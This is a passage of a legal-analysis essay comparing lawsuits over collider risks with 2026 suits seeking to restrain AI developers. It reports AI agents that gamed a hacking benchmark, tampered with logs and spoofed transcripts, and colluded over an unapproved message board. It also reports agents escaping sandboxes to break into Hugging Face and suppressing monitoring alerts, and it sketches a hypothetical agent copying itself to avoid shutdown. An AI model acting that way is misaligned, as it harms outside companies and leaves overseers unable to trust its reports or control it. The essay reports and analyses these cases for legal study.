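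In 2009 Johnson described his preliminary assessment as "unpromising for CERN", and in 2021 he thought a court might find the safety case unpersuasive as it then stood. He wanted a judge to hear witnesses, see the documents and then decide whether the collider should stop. He never said himself that it should.

### Why trust judges more than agencies?

In 2016 Johnson argued that a scientific agency may judge such risks worse than a lawyer would when the experiment is its own. Part of his explanation was moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when other people would suffer some of the harm. Physicists often point out that they and their children would die too. Johnson answered with a story from the memoir of Mike Mullane, a space shuttle astronaut. During one re-entry, Mullane stayed on the upper deck to enjoy the view instead of sitting below, beside the escape hatch he was supposed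 to open in an emergency. He was willing to risk his own life and those of his four crewmates for the experience.

Agencies also protect their budgets and reputations, and their managers rarely suffer for a danger that appears years later. Johnson argued that experts have the same mental biases as other people and tend to be more overconfident. He therefore wanted courts to review an agency's dangerous experiments without deferring to the agency's view of the risk.

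One of his examples is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under a football stand at the University of Chicago during the Second World War. Fermi's superior, Arthur Compton, knew that a runaway reaction in the city would be a disaster, but he decided not to tell the university's president, Robert Maynard Hutchins, who was a legal scholar. Compton later explained that Hutchins could only have said no, and that "this answer would have been wrong".

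Johnson uses the episode to show how scientists exempt themselves from outside control. The episode also shows a drawback of giving outsiders a veto, because a cautious lawyer might have stopped a reactor that ran safely, although one success does not prove that the risk was reasonable.

The strongest argument for judges is that they gain nothing from the experiment, while the agency may lose a project it has spent decades planning. Johnson's psychological argument is weaker because judges have the same biases. He says people underestimate disasters they find hard to imagine, and a black hole that destroys the planet is as hard for a judge to imagine as for a physicist. He also quotes Chief Justice William Rehnquist's remark that judges cannot escape the influence of public opinion in the long run, and by 2008 much of the press was treating the collider's critics as a joke.

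### Could any frontier experiment pass?

A court that applied Johnson's factors strictly would rule against almost all frontier research, because such research nearly always involves new theory, complicated calculations and a small group of experts who want the experiment to go ahead. Johnson recognised this danger, and in 2021 he set the conditions that plaintiffs and defendants must each sometimes be able to win. A general suspicion that science might be wrong is not enough, because it applies equally to every experiment.

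Johnson's conditions describe the result he wants but not how to reach it. He gives the factors no weights, sets no threshold, and names no frontier experiment that would pass. Two careful judges could agree on every fact about CERN and still reach opposite decisions. Johnson would answer that courts decide ordinary negligence cases in the same way, by asking what a reasonable person would do. But judges and jurors have no experience of colliders to draw on, as they do when deciding how a reasonable driver behaves.

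Nima Arkani-Hamed, a theoretical physicist in Princeton, told the *New York Times* that there was a minuscule probability that the collider "might make dragons that might eat us up". He was mocking the idea that a non-zero probability is a reason to worry, since quantum mechanics gives almost anything some tiny chance of happening. Johnson rightly called this a straw man, because the critics had described a particular way the collider might cause harm, and nobody had described how it might make dragons.

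Johnson also anticipated a more serious reply, that a critic who thinks the safety case contains a mistake should point it out. He thought this was fair among scientists, but not as a justification for exposing the public to a risk. The physicists are still right that an author's bias, which may lead him to overlook an error, doesn't affect how long white dwarfs survive, and any astronomer can check whether the old ones are still there. A judge who reviews the assessors can learn how far to trust their reassurance, but even if she decides that their safety report is worthless, that doesn't show that the danger from black holes is real.

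The judge would therefore need some other reason to take the danger seriously before examining the people who deny it. Germany's requirement that plaintiffs substantiate their claims could supply one. The court would examine the quality and independence of the safety case only after the plaintiff had done so. Schröter would still have lost at the first stage, but a plaintiff relying on Plaga's paper might have reached the second.

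A judge could also order a milder remedy than a shutdown. If the main fault is a lack of independence, the judge could order a new assessment by people with no stake in the experiment and limit the collision energy until they finish. In 2003, Kent had suggested something similar for future experiments. He wanted society to agree on an acceptable risk well in advance, and experts without a stake to help decide whether the experiment met it.

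### The experiment that a court did stop

An American court had already halted a novel experiment in 1984. Scientists at the University of California wanted to spray potato plants with genetically altered bacteria to reduce frost damage. They had removed the gene that makes ordinary bacteria of this type help ice form on leaves. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that oversaw such research, approved the test. The Foundation on Economic Trends, led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued under NEPA and won a preliminary injunction.

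In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit upheld the injunction against this experiment but lifted a broader ban on approving similar ones. The judges found that the NIH had not properly considered whether the bacteria might spread beyond the test field, and that NEPA required it to do so before giving approval. They did not find that the bacteria were dangerous.

Rifkin's group had several advantages over Sancho and Wagner. The NIH could allow or forbid the test, so an order against the agency would stop it, whereas no American agency could stop the LHC. The concern that living bacteria might multiply and spread did not depend on a new theory of physics. The NIH had also left an obvious gap in its assessment, while CERN's physicists had examined the feared black holes at great length.

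The judges in *Heckler* came close to reviewing the assessors, because they asked whether the agency had looked carefully at the danger without judging the biology themselves. But they could look to a statute for what the agency was supposed to examine, and a judge would have no such list under Johnson's general claim of negligence. The Brookhaven collider would have been a better target for a suit of this kind than the LHC, because a federal department funded and controlled it.

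The victory in *Heckler* only delayed the scientists, who sprayed their potatoes in 1987 after further government review. A similar suit would be harder to win now, because the Supreme Court's 2025 railway ruling requires judges to defer substantially to an agency's decision about how much to study.

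## 2023 to 2026: claims of AI catastrophe reach the courts

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in San Francisco Superior Court because its AI agents had broken into another company's computers in July. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by itself, for example by writing and running code. The suit is titled *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Rifkin could challenge a federal agency's approval of the potato experiment, but Bonta had no comparable approval to challenge because OpenAI hadn't needed one to test its agents. He could, however, point to an accident that had already happened, which no collider plaintiff could do.

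### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models. The agents that broke into it were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep it away from the open internet and the other agents. According to KQED, the models were told to hack but were not told to leave the sandbox.

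OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the company said that its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, and OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

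In August a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI. Their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General as *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), describes the intruder as a single agent. Three outside researchers soon found that there had been hundreds of agents. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices working out what the agents had done. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), mostly covers the week from 7 to 13 July.

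Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary of the findings that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used a message board that OpenAI had not approved. Within four hours they developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it, and tried to tamper with logs. In *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a commentary on METR's report, noze wrote that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

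Accounts of the motive differ. OpenAI said the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test. METR's investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scoring program worked. In both accounts, the models attacked an outside company to do better on a test, although nobody had told them to.

The investigators were more independent than CERN's reviewers, since none of them worked for OpenAI and they took no payment. But they depended on the company for access, and it could redact their report. They wrote that, apart from the cuts they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They found that 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. Anyone who relies on such records in court will first have to show that they are genuine.

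In August, OpenAI said it would slow the development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems. The same month, Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation into the company (Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026)).

### What California has to prove

Bonta relies on two general state laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the attorney general can enforce it without showing that he was harmed himself. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials sue to end a public nuisance. This is something that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people by harming their health or interfering with their use of their property. A typical example is a factory that fills a town with smoke.

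He wants an injunction, abatement of the nuisance and civil penalties. Boone reports that he also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he considers risky.

Most of Bonta's allegations concern past events. He says OpenAI knew that its models could behave destructively and deceptively, yet deliberately left out or removed safeguards when it experimented with them. It had assured the public that it tested models under strict control. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped.

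Bonta dismisses talk of rogue machines as "science fiction fantasies" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". This makes his case much easier to prove, because he only has to persuade a judge that a company ran a dangerous test carelessly and misled people about its precautions, not that AI might permanently escape human control.

Future risk matters mainly for the remedy, because a judge will want to know whether similar break-ins are likely before granting an injunction. As evidence that they are, the California Attorney General cites OpenAI's statement to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also cites later attacks on outside databases and one that gave agents administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems. He quotes current and former employees who fear a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term",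 but a judge could rule for California without relying on that warning.

The nuisance claim depends more on future risk than the claim about misleading statements does. The July attack struck one company, but a public nuisance has to affect many people, so Bonta argues that almost anything connected to the internet could be at risk in a future incident. He also argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. If the judge thinks future incidents are unlikely, the nuisance argument becomes much weaker.

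Courts also disagree about how far nuisance law reaches beyond smoke and noise. In 2017 a California appeals court applied it to paint manufacturers that had promoted lead paint for use in homes, knowing it was poisonous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply the state's nuisance law to a maker of opioid painkillers. The California ruling helps Bonta because it gave weight to what the companies knew, and he says OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

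OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said that since July, OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. His reply may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it doesn't address the allegation that the company misled people about them.

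Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. If the case survives a motion to dismiss, discovery could produce the internal records he has been unable to get. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so in early December OpenAI still had time to respond.

### Different plaintiffs, different things to prove

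Other plaintiffs have asked courts to restrict an AI company's plans, though several sued over something other than catastrophe. The table lists the main civil cases by what the plaintiff has to prove, starting with past events.

| What the plaintiff must prove | Parties | Legal claim | Order sought | Procedural history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past break-ins, poor safeguards and misleading assurances | California against OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Injunction, abatement, penalties and surrender of profits | Filed 16 November 2026 |
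| Harm to users and false statements about safety | Florida against OpenAI and Sam Altman | Ten counts, including misrepresentation | No new models without independent guardrails; no ChatGPT for minors | Motion pending in mid-November 2026 |
| Harm to users | Eight states against OpenAI | Claims that ChatGPT coached users to hurt themselves or others | Penalties; no self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values | Filed October 2026 |
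| A broken promise to run OpenAI as a charity | Elon Musk against OpenAI, Altman and others | Breach of charitable trust and other claims | Halt to OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company | Preliminary injunction refused in March 2025; sent to a jury trial in January 2026 |
| Past hacking and a serious risk of future catastrophe | Four nonprofits against five AI developers | Unfair competition, partly based on public nuisance | Halt to new frontier models | No ruling by 13 November 2026 |

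Florida sued before the break-in, on 1 June 2026, in the Highlands County circuit court. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities and their chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. Over more than 80 pages, the state blames ChatGPT for suicides, mass shootings, fraud and cognitive decline among minors, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. The state wants damages and up to $10,000 for each violation.

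On 28 September the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Uthmeier's evidence includes the Hugging Face break-in, an attack on the coding service RubyGems and attempts to hack US government websites. In the same motion, he asked the court to keep minors off ChatGPT and restrict its use of first-person language.

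If Florida proves that ChatGPT harms children and that OpenAI misrepresented its safety, a judge could reasonably order the company to change its advertising or exclude minors. But neither finding would show that training a new model is dangerous. To show that in this motion, Florida has to rely on the break-ins, which happened after it sued and involved experimental agents rather than teenagers using a chatbot.

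Uthmeier's best argument may be that OpenAI has asked to be restrained. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," his office wrote in the motion, alluding to Odysseus, who had his crew bind him so he could not steer towards the Sirens. Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request. Pusateri answered that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards, and that safety rules should apply to the whole industry. A voluntary pause may make an injunction seem less urgent, but OpenAI can end it at any time.

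Companies that agree with each other to slow down also risk antitrust lawsuits. In September 2026, a plaintiff accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming their paying subscribers (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiff must prove an unlawful agreement but need not show whether AI is dangerous. Slowing down under a court order would be legally safer, because each company would be obeying a judge instead of making a deal with its rivals.

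The eight states that sued in October also began with harm to individual users, including teenagers, but their proposed ban on self-improving models goes much further. It covers AI systems that help build their more capable successors. OpenAI could continue only if it ensured that such models were "aligned with human values", and nobody has an agreed test for that. A judge must tell a defendant clearly what an injunction forbids, so the states would probably need to replace the phrase with specific safety checks.

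### Musk and the promise of a charity

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and later sued over its plan to become a for-profit company. His *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) in *Musk v. Altman* accuses the defendants of breach of charitable trust, antitrust violations, false advertising and racketeering. Musk has often warned that AI could destroy civilisation, and the founders said they wanted a charity so that the technology would be safe and benefit everyone. But the charitable trust claim depends on what OpenAI promised its donors and whether it broke that promise.

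Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk a preliminary injunction in March 2025, before he filed that version of his complaint in May. She thought it was a toss-up whether his donations had created a charitable trust at all, and offered him an early trial on that question. The irreparable harm she discussed was the use of charitable money to build a private business. A court could therefore rule on the case without deciding how dangerous advanced AI is. In January 2026 she sent the case to a jury trial.

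Others tried to bring safety into the case. The court papers that Law360 lists with the ruling include a brief from Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety, and Microsoft's opposition to it. Encode argued that the public had a strong interest in keeping such a powerful technology under a charity that had to put safety first. Encode thus treated the danger as a reason to enforce the promise, which is much easier to establish than a claim that catastrophe will follow if OpenAI breaks it. But a win would change only who controls OpenAI and for what purpose, and a charity could go on building the same models.

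California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked the court to dismiss the claims against him in that dispute. OpenAI later completed its restructuring, which was tied to an agreement with Bonta. He is now suing the restructured company.

### The suit to stop frontier AI

In June 2023, anonymous plaintiffs sued OpenAI and Microsoft in federal court in San Francisco, mainly for collecting personal data without permission. They also described AI as a threat to humanity and asked for a temporary freeze on its commercial development. They withdrew the suit that September. Another group then brought a very similar case, and in May 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the complaint but allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite it. He objected that it was full of policy grievances that did not belong in federal court, much as Gillmor had sent the collider debate back to the political process.

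On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued over the danger itself, asking San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing more advanced models. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and Public Citizen, the same consumer group that had sued over tyre-pressure monitors. Their lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, is a former attorney general of New Jersey.

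In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the defendant companies themselves expect a serious chance of disaster, including the death of everyone on Earth. The plaintiffs agree, writing that "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," and argue that "Defendants must be stopped."

Like Sancho and Wagner, the nonprofits need a law that somebody is breaking. They use the same Unfair Competition Law as Bonta and list five practices that they consider unlawful, which Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) sets out:

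- letting AI systems improve themselves in a repeating cycle
- developing artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most mental tasks, or superintelligence, which would exceed them
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

Hacking is the easiest of these to fit into existing law because breaking into computers is already illegal, but the plaintiffs must still show that a developer is legally responsible for its agent's actions. No general law forbids a company to develop artificial general intelligence, so the nonprofits' case against that work depends on arguing that it is unfair or a public nuisance. A judge who accepts the hacking claim could order better containment without stopping anyone from building a more capable model.

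Private plaintiffs under this law must also show that they have lost money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits say they have diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the threats from AI. A 2023 ruling in a doctors' association's case against the insurer Aetna gives them some support. California's Supreme Court held that an organisation can qualify if it spends staff time countering a practice that threatens its existing mission, as long as that time is separate from work on the lawsuit. This lets the nonprofits point to a loss they have already suffered, even though the catastrophe they want to prevent is in the future.

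The nonprofits begin their evidence with past incidents. Besides the July break-in, they cite an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder, and an agent that got round a paywall to read Georgia's vote counts. Their sources for these four examples all concern agents from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the nonprofits may need to rely more on future danger in their claims against Google, Meta and SpaceX.

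These incidents support the claim that developers cannot always control their agents. They are much weaker evidence that a future system will kill everyone. No agent caused a death in any of the four examples, and bypassing a paywall does not show that an agent could survive a determined attempt to shut it down. The nonprofits try to support the extinction claim with the companies' own predictions.

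Some of those predictions are stronger evidence than others. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. The remark sounds at least partly like a joke. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent, but he did not limit that phrase to extinction. A Google DeepMind paper lists harms that would "permanently destroy humanity" among the possible results of artificial general intelligence, and describes such intelligence as plausible by 2030.

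The nonprofits' most recent example comes from the document Anthropic filed to prepare for selling shares to the public. In a version dated 10 November, two days before the suit, the company warned that an AI catastrophe might cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. Lawyers write such warnings partly to protect a company from its own investors, so this one is poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. It does more to show that Anthropic knew about the danger and took it seriously enough to disclose it.

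A judge can use all these statements against the people who made them, so the defendants will find it awkward to call the risk imaginary. CERN's physicists had always denied any danger, but the AI companies can accept that AI is dangerous and still argue that they are managing the risk or that stopping would be worse. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its allies answer in their complaint that the developers do not understand how their systems work internally and have no reliable way to control them. If the case reaches trial, the judge will probably have to hear experts on that dispute, which none of the collider courts did.

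Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Bot Mutiny found no reported ruling by 13 November, so no judge had yet said whether a risk of human extinction could justify stopping the work.

### Protesters who plead necessity

Criminal defendants can also raise the danger in court. Members of Stop AI, a San Francisco group that wants to ban superintelligence, faced prosecution for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. They hoped to argue to a jury that they had acted out of necessity because of the threat of extinction. In November 2025, an investigator from the public defender's office walked onto a stage in San Francisco where Altman was speaking and served him with a subpoena to testify.

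Necessity excuses a minor crime that someone commits to prevent a greater harm, such as breaking into a cabin to escape a blizzard. In California, the defendant must prove that there was an emergency, that no adequate legal alternative existed and that the crime did not create a greater danger than the one it was meant to avoid. The defendant must also have reasonably believed that the act was necessary.

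Extinction would easily outweigh a blocked doorway, but the defence's other requirements are much harder to meet. A protester would have to explain why the danger was an emergency on that day, and how keeping employees out of one building for a few hours could reduce it. The growing number of civil suits makes the defence harder still, because prosecutors can now cite them as a legal alternative.

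## How the collider rulings would apply to an AI catastrophe claim

Suppose ten residents of Honolulu ask the federal court there to stop an American company from training its next AI model, or from releasing it if training has finished. They fear the model will escape the company's control and kill everyone, including them. Unlike CERN, the company has no treaty immunity, so it must answer the suit, and it can obey an order because it controls its own computers. The residents would therefore avoid the problem that ended Schröter's case in Zurich. They would have more trouble meeting the American rules on standing, which have become stricter since Wagner lost in 2010.

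In May 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer who campaigns on AI safety, brought a similar suit against OpenAI in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, which had dismissed Sancho and Wagner's case. He wanted to keep the company's products out of Hawaii until it could show that it had comprehensive safety measures. His Scientific American article, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, cited a 2023 statement, signed by Altman among others, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Judge Jill Otake dismissed the suit for lack of standing but let Hunt rewrite most of his complaint.

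### Injury after *Clapper*

Otake relied on *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), in which lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they thought the government would use it to intercept their calls to people abroad. The Supreme Court ruled against them 5 to 4, holding that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" and that their fear depended on a chain of guesses about what officials would do. They had spent money to avoid interception, but the Court held that people cannot create an injury by paying to avoid a hypothetical danger.

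If judges applied that phrase literally, hardly anyone could sue over an unlikely catastrophe. But the Court acknowledged in a footnote that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" instead, and in 2014 it treated the two tests as alternatives. The Ninth Circuit has also remained fairly generous to plaintiffs. In 2018 it let customers of the shoe retailer Zappos sue over personal data that hackers had stolen, although nobody had yet misused those customers' data. The Honolulu residents should therefore argue that the model poses a substantial risk, a test that Otake did not discuss.

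Her ruling is also a weaker precedent against them than it looks. She quoted eight of Hunt's allegations to show that they were speculative. They concerned matters such as jobs, tourism, the Hawaiian language and misinformation, and none was about extinction. She also objected that Hunt had not shown how AI would affect him differently from other residents. That objection makes sense for a complaint about the state's economy, but the Supreme Court said in 2016 that each victim of a mass accident suffers a personal injury.

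The residents would be wise to start with what AI agents have already done. Wen, a lawyer who writes on class actions, draws this lesson from a recent privacy case. The plaintiffs described what an AI tool could do with their data but not what it had done, and the court found no injury. The court also noted that they could remove any future risk by switching the feature off, an option the residents don't have when someone else is training the model.

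### What experts estimate

Wagner could not offer a court any accepted figure for the risk, but the residents would have several, some from people who build the technology. CERN's theorists never gave warnings about black holes like those some AI developers have given about AI. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a post that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), agreed with him and gave his own estimate. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

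Three surveys cover a wider range of expert opinion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how 1,321 AI researchers answered a question in a large 2023 survey. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which experts considered slow and rapid AI progress separately.

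| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 272 experts, 2025 | Catastrophe, such as over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2025 to 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2030 / by 2100 | Median 0.08% / 2% |
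| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, rapid progress | The same | By 2030 / by 2100 | Median 1% / 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | Median 62% |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Above 10% |

The figures differ so much partly because the questions were different. In the 2025 study, a large enough financial loss counted as a catastrophe, and the 24 risks included environmental harm and unemployment. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* points out that many frameworks for managing risk treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. But the study's result is not evidence of a 10 per cent chance that most people will die.

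Even the lower estimates are high by the standards of the American cases. If more than a tenth of humanity dies, an average person has at least a one in ten chance of dying. The median estimate for rapid progress therefore implies that each resident has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying this way by 2030, and the estimate for slow progress implies at least 1 in 12,500. The D.C. Circuit let an environmental group sue over a lifetime skin cancer risk of 1 in 129,000.

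These figures cover all AI systems, however, and the residents are suing over one model. None of the surveys asked about a particular model, but if this one accounted for a hundredth of the danger, each resident's risk would be about 1 in 100,000 with rapid progress and 1 in 1.25 million with slow progress. Hubinger's evidence might even help the company, because Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reports that he considers the risk from existing models "low" and worries about future systems that could improve themselves.

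A judge would also ask how the probabilities were estimated. The California farmers who feared salty irrigation water had a model based on 71 years of records. Estimates of AI catastrophe are personal judgements, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that no scientific method can determine the odds. In an earlier survey about human extinction, changing the answer format from a percentage to "1 in X" lowered the median estimate by a factor of about 750,000. The AI estimates are good evidence that informed people take the danger seriously, but a court should not treat them as measurements.

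The residents may not be able to use every warning against every company. Under the federal rules of evidence, an employee's statement about his work can count against his employer if he made it while he worked there. Hubinger's warning might therefore count against Anthropic but not against OpenAI. Coxon wrote his after resigning, so it might not count against his former employer under this rule.

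### Rival developers

Wagner failed on causation because the American agencies did not control the collider. The residents have sued the company that makes the model, so they should meet the causation requirement unless the disaster they fear depends on a criminal stealing or misusing the model.

Redressability is harder to show. OpenAI told Otake that its competitors could go on offering similar systems in Hawaii whatever she ordered, and she agreed. Hunt had cited *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a state challenge the federal government's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, even though regulation would have reduced global warming only a little. Otake replied that Congress had authorised that kind of challenge, which lowers the usual requirements, and that Hunt had no comparable right. In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), the Ninth Circuit accepted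 that climate change was harming a group of young people, but held that a federal court could not order the national plan they wanted for phasing out fossil fuels.

The residents' chances depend on how they describe the danger. If they say that AI in general may kill them, stopping one company would leave most of the danger in place. The company could quote people who share the residents' fears. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that avoiding extinction would take coordination among "all relevant companies and governments". If the residents say that this model is unusually dangerous, perhaps because it is far ahead of the others or the company tests it carelessly, an order would remove that danger, and Posner required only that an order reduce the probability of harm. The company would probably answer that a rival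 will build an equivalent within months, and the judge would then need evidence about how far ahead the company is.

The four nonprofits in San Francisco reduced this problem by suing five developers together, though developers abroad could still continue their work. They also chose a state court, where the federal standing rules do not apply. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that medical groups opposed to abortion could not challenge the rules for an abortion drug merely because they had spent money and effort opposing those rules. The nonprofits' claim that they diverted resources to AI would probably fail in federal court for the same reason, but California's standing rules are less strict. The Honolulu residents might also do better in a state court. Hunt argued that Hawaii's judges accept expertise and long involvement in an issue as grounds to sue, and Otake answered that the federal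 standard is stricter.

### The claim in Germany

German residents who used the constitutional test would sue their government, not the AI company, for failing to protect them. They would first have to substantiate the danger, and might describe a company that trains an agent that is good at hacking. In their account, the agent leaves its test environment because this helps it complete its task, takes over other companies' computers and copies itself so that nobody can shut it down. It later kills many people, either to protect itself or as a side effect of pursuing some goal.

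The break-in at Hugging Face, which the California Attorney General says lasted about two and a half days, supports the early part of this account. The BVerfG requires a causal chain that others can test independently, and researchers can test whether other models also leave their sandboxes. But no incident has come close to the last steps of the AI account, and the residents would need to answer experts who think people could shut such a system down or stop it before it killed anyone.

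A German court would probably not require evidence that every step had already happened. If the feared harm is apocalyptic, it is enough that scientists discuss an intelligible way it could happen or cannot fully exclude it. Most scientists who examined the collider rejected the premises of the disaster scenarios, whereas the median AI researcher in 2023 put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5 per cent. The AI claim falls between Schröter's case and the nuclear cases. Nobody disputes that AI agents can break into computers, just as nobody disputed that plutonium is deadly, but experts disagree about whether an agent could kill everyone.

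The residents would still have to show that the state had done nothing or that its measures were wholly inadequate. The government could point to the European Union's AI Act. Since August 2026, Article 93 of the Act has let the European Commission require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. The residents could reply that the EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes, but one abandoned proposal hardly makes the whole system inadequate. The residents would have a stronger claim if Germany were paying to train the model, because a state that takes part in creating such a risk must stop doing so. Otherwise, the court would probably accept that the danger is serious and leave the response to the government, much as it did with the duty to protect in its 2021 climate ruling.

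### Johnson's factors

Under Johnson's proposal, the judge would examine how the company concluded that its model was safe. The theory behind that conclusion would be weak. Physicists disagreed about black holes, but they had equations that predicted how one would grow. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a more capable model will behave, and one of Anthropic's research leaders says the company has no plan for superintelligence.

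The judge could also find evidence of faulty work. Boone reports that California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI discovered agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that models get harder to supervise as they become more capable. A company that reports such failures deserves some credit for honesty, but a judge could reasonably doubt an assurance that depends on the same monitoring. The earlier escapes that OpenAI allegedly overlooked would count as neglect.

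Like CERN, AI companies do much of their own safety testing. But independent experts are easier to find in AI than they were in particle physics, as METR's investigation of the July attack showed. The table compares the results under all three approaches, using OpenAI's record where the example needs a company's history.

| Test | LHC | AI model in the example |
|---|---|---|
| US: injury in fact | Failed; speculative fear | Uncertain; estimates exist, but not for one model |
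| US: causation | Failed; agencies did not control the LHC | Probably passes |
| US: redressability | Failed; CERN not a party | Uncertain; rivals may build an equivalent |
| Germany: substantiation | Failed; no coherent account | Probably passes, though the last steps are disputed |
| Germany: state's duty to protect | No need to decide whether it covers CERN | Probably no breach; regulators can act |
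| Johnson: weak theory | Safety case changed twice in nine years | Serious concern |
| Johnson: faulty work | No error shown in the 2008 case | Serious concern after failures of containment and monitoring |
| Johnson: credulity and neglect | Some signs | Serious concern if California proves its allegations |
| Johnson: lack of independence | Serious concern | Serious concern unless outsiders have full access |
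| Johnson: fraud | No sign | California alleges false assurances; no court has ruled on this |

The residents' case is strongest under Johnson's factors. He designed these to test reassurances, but a fair judge would also apply them to the warnings. Hubinger's estimate is as hard to check as a company's claim that its model is safe, because both depend on the same undeveloped science. Warnings from inside a company may also advertise how powerful its product is, although Coxon denied that his was a "marketing stunt". Unlike the collider's critics, the residents can also rely on recorded incidents, which do not depend on anyone's motives.

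### Evidence and timing

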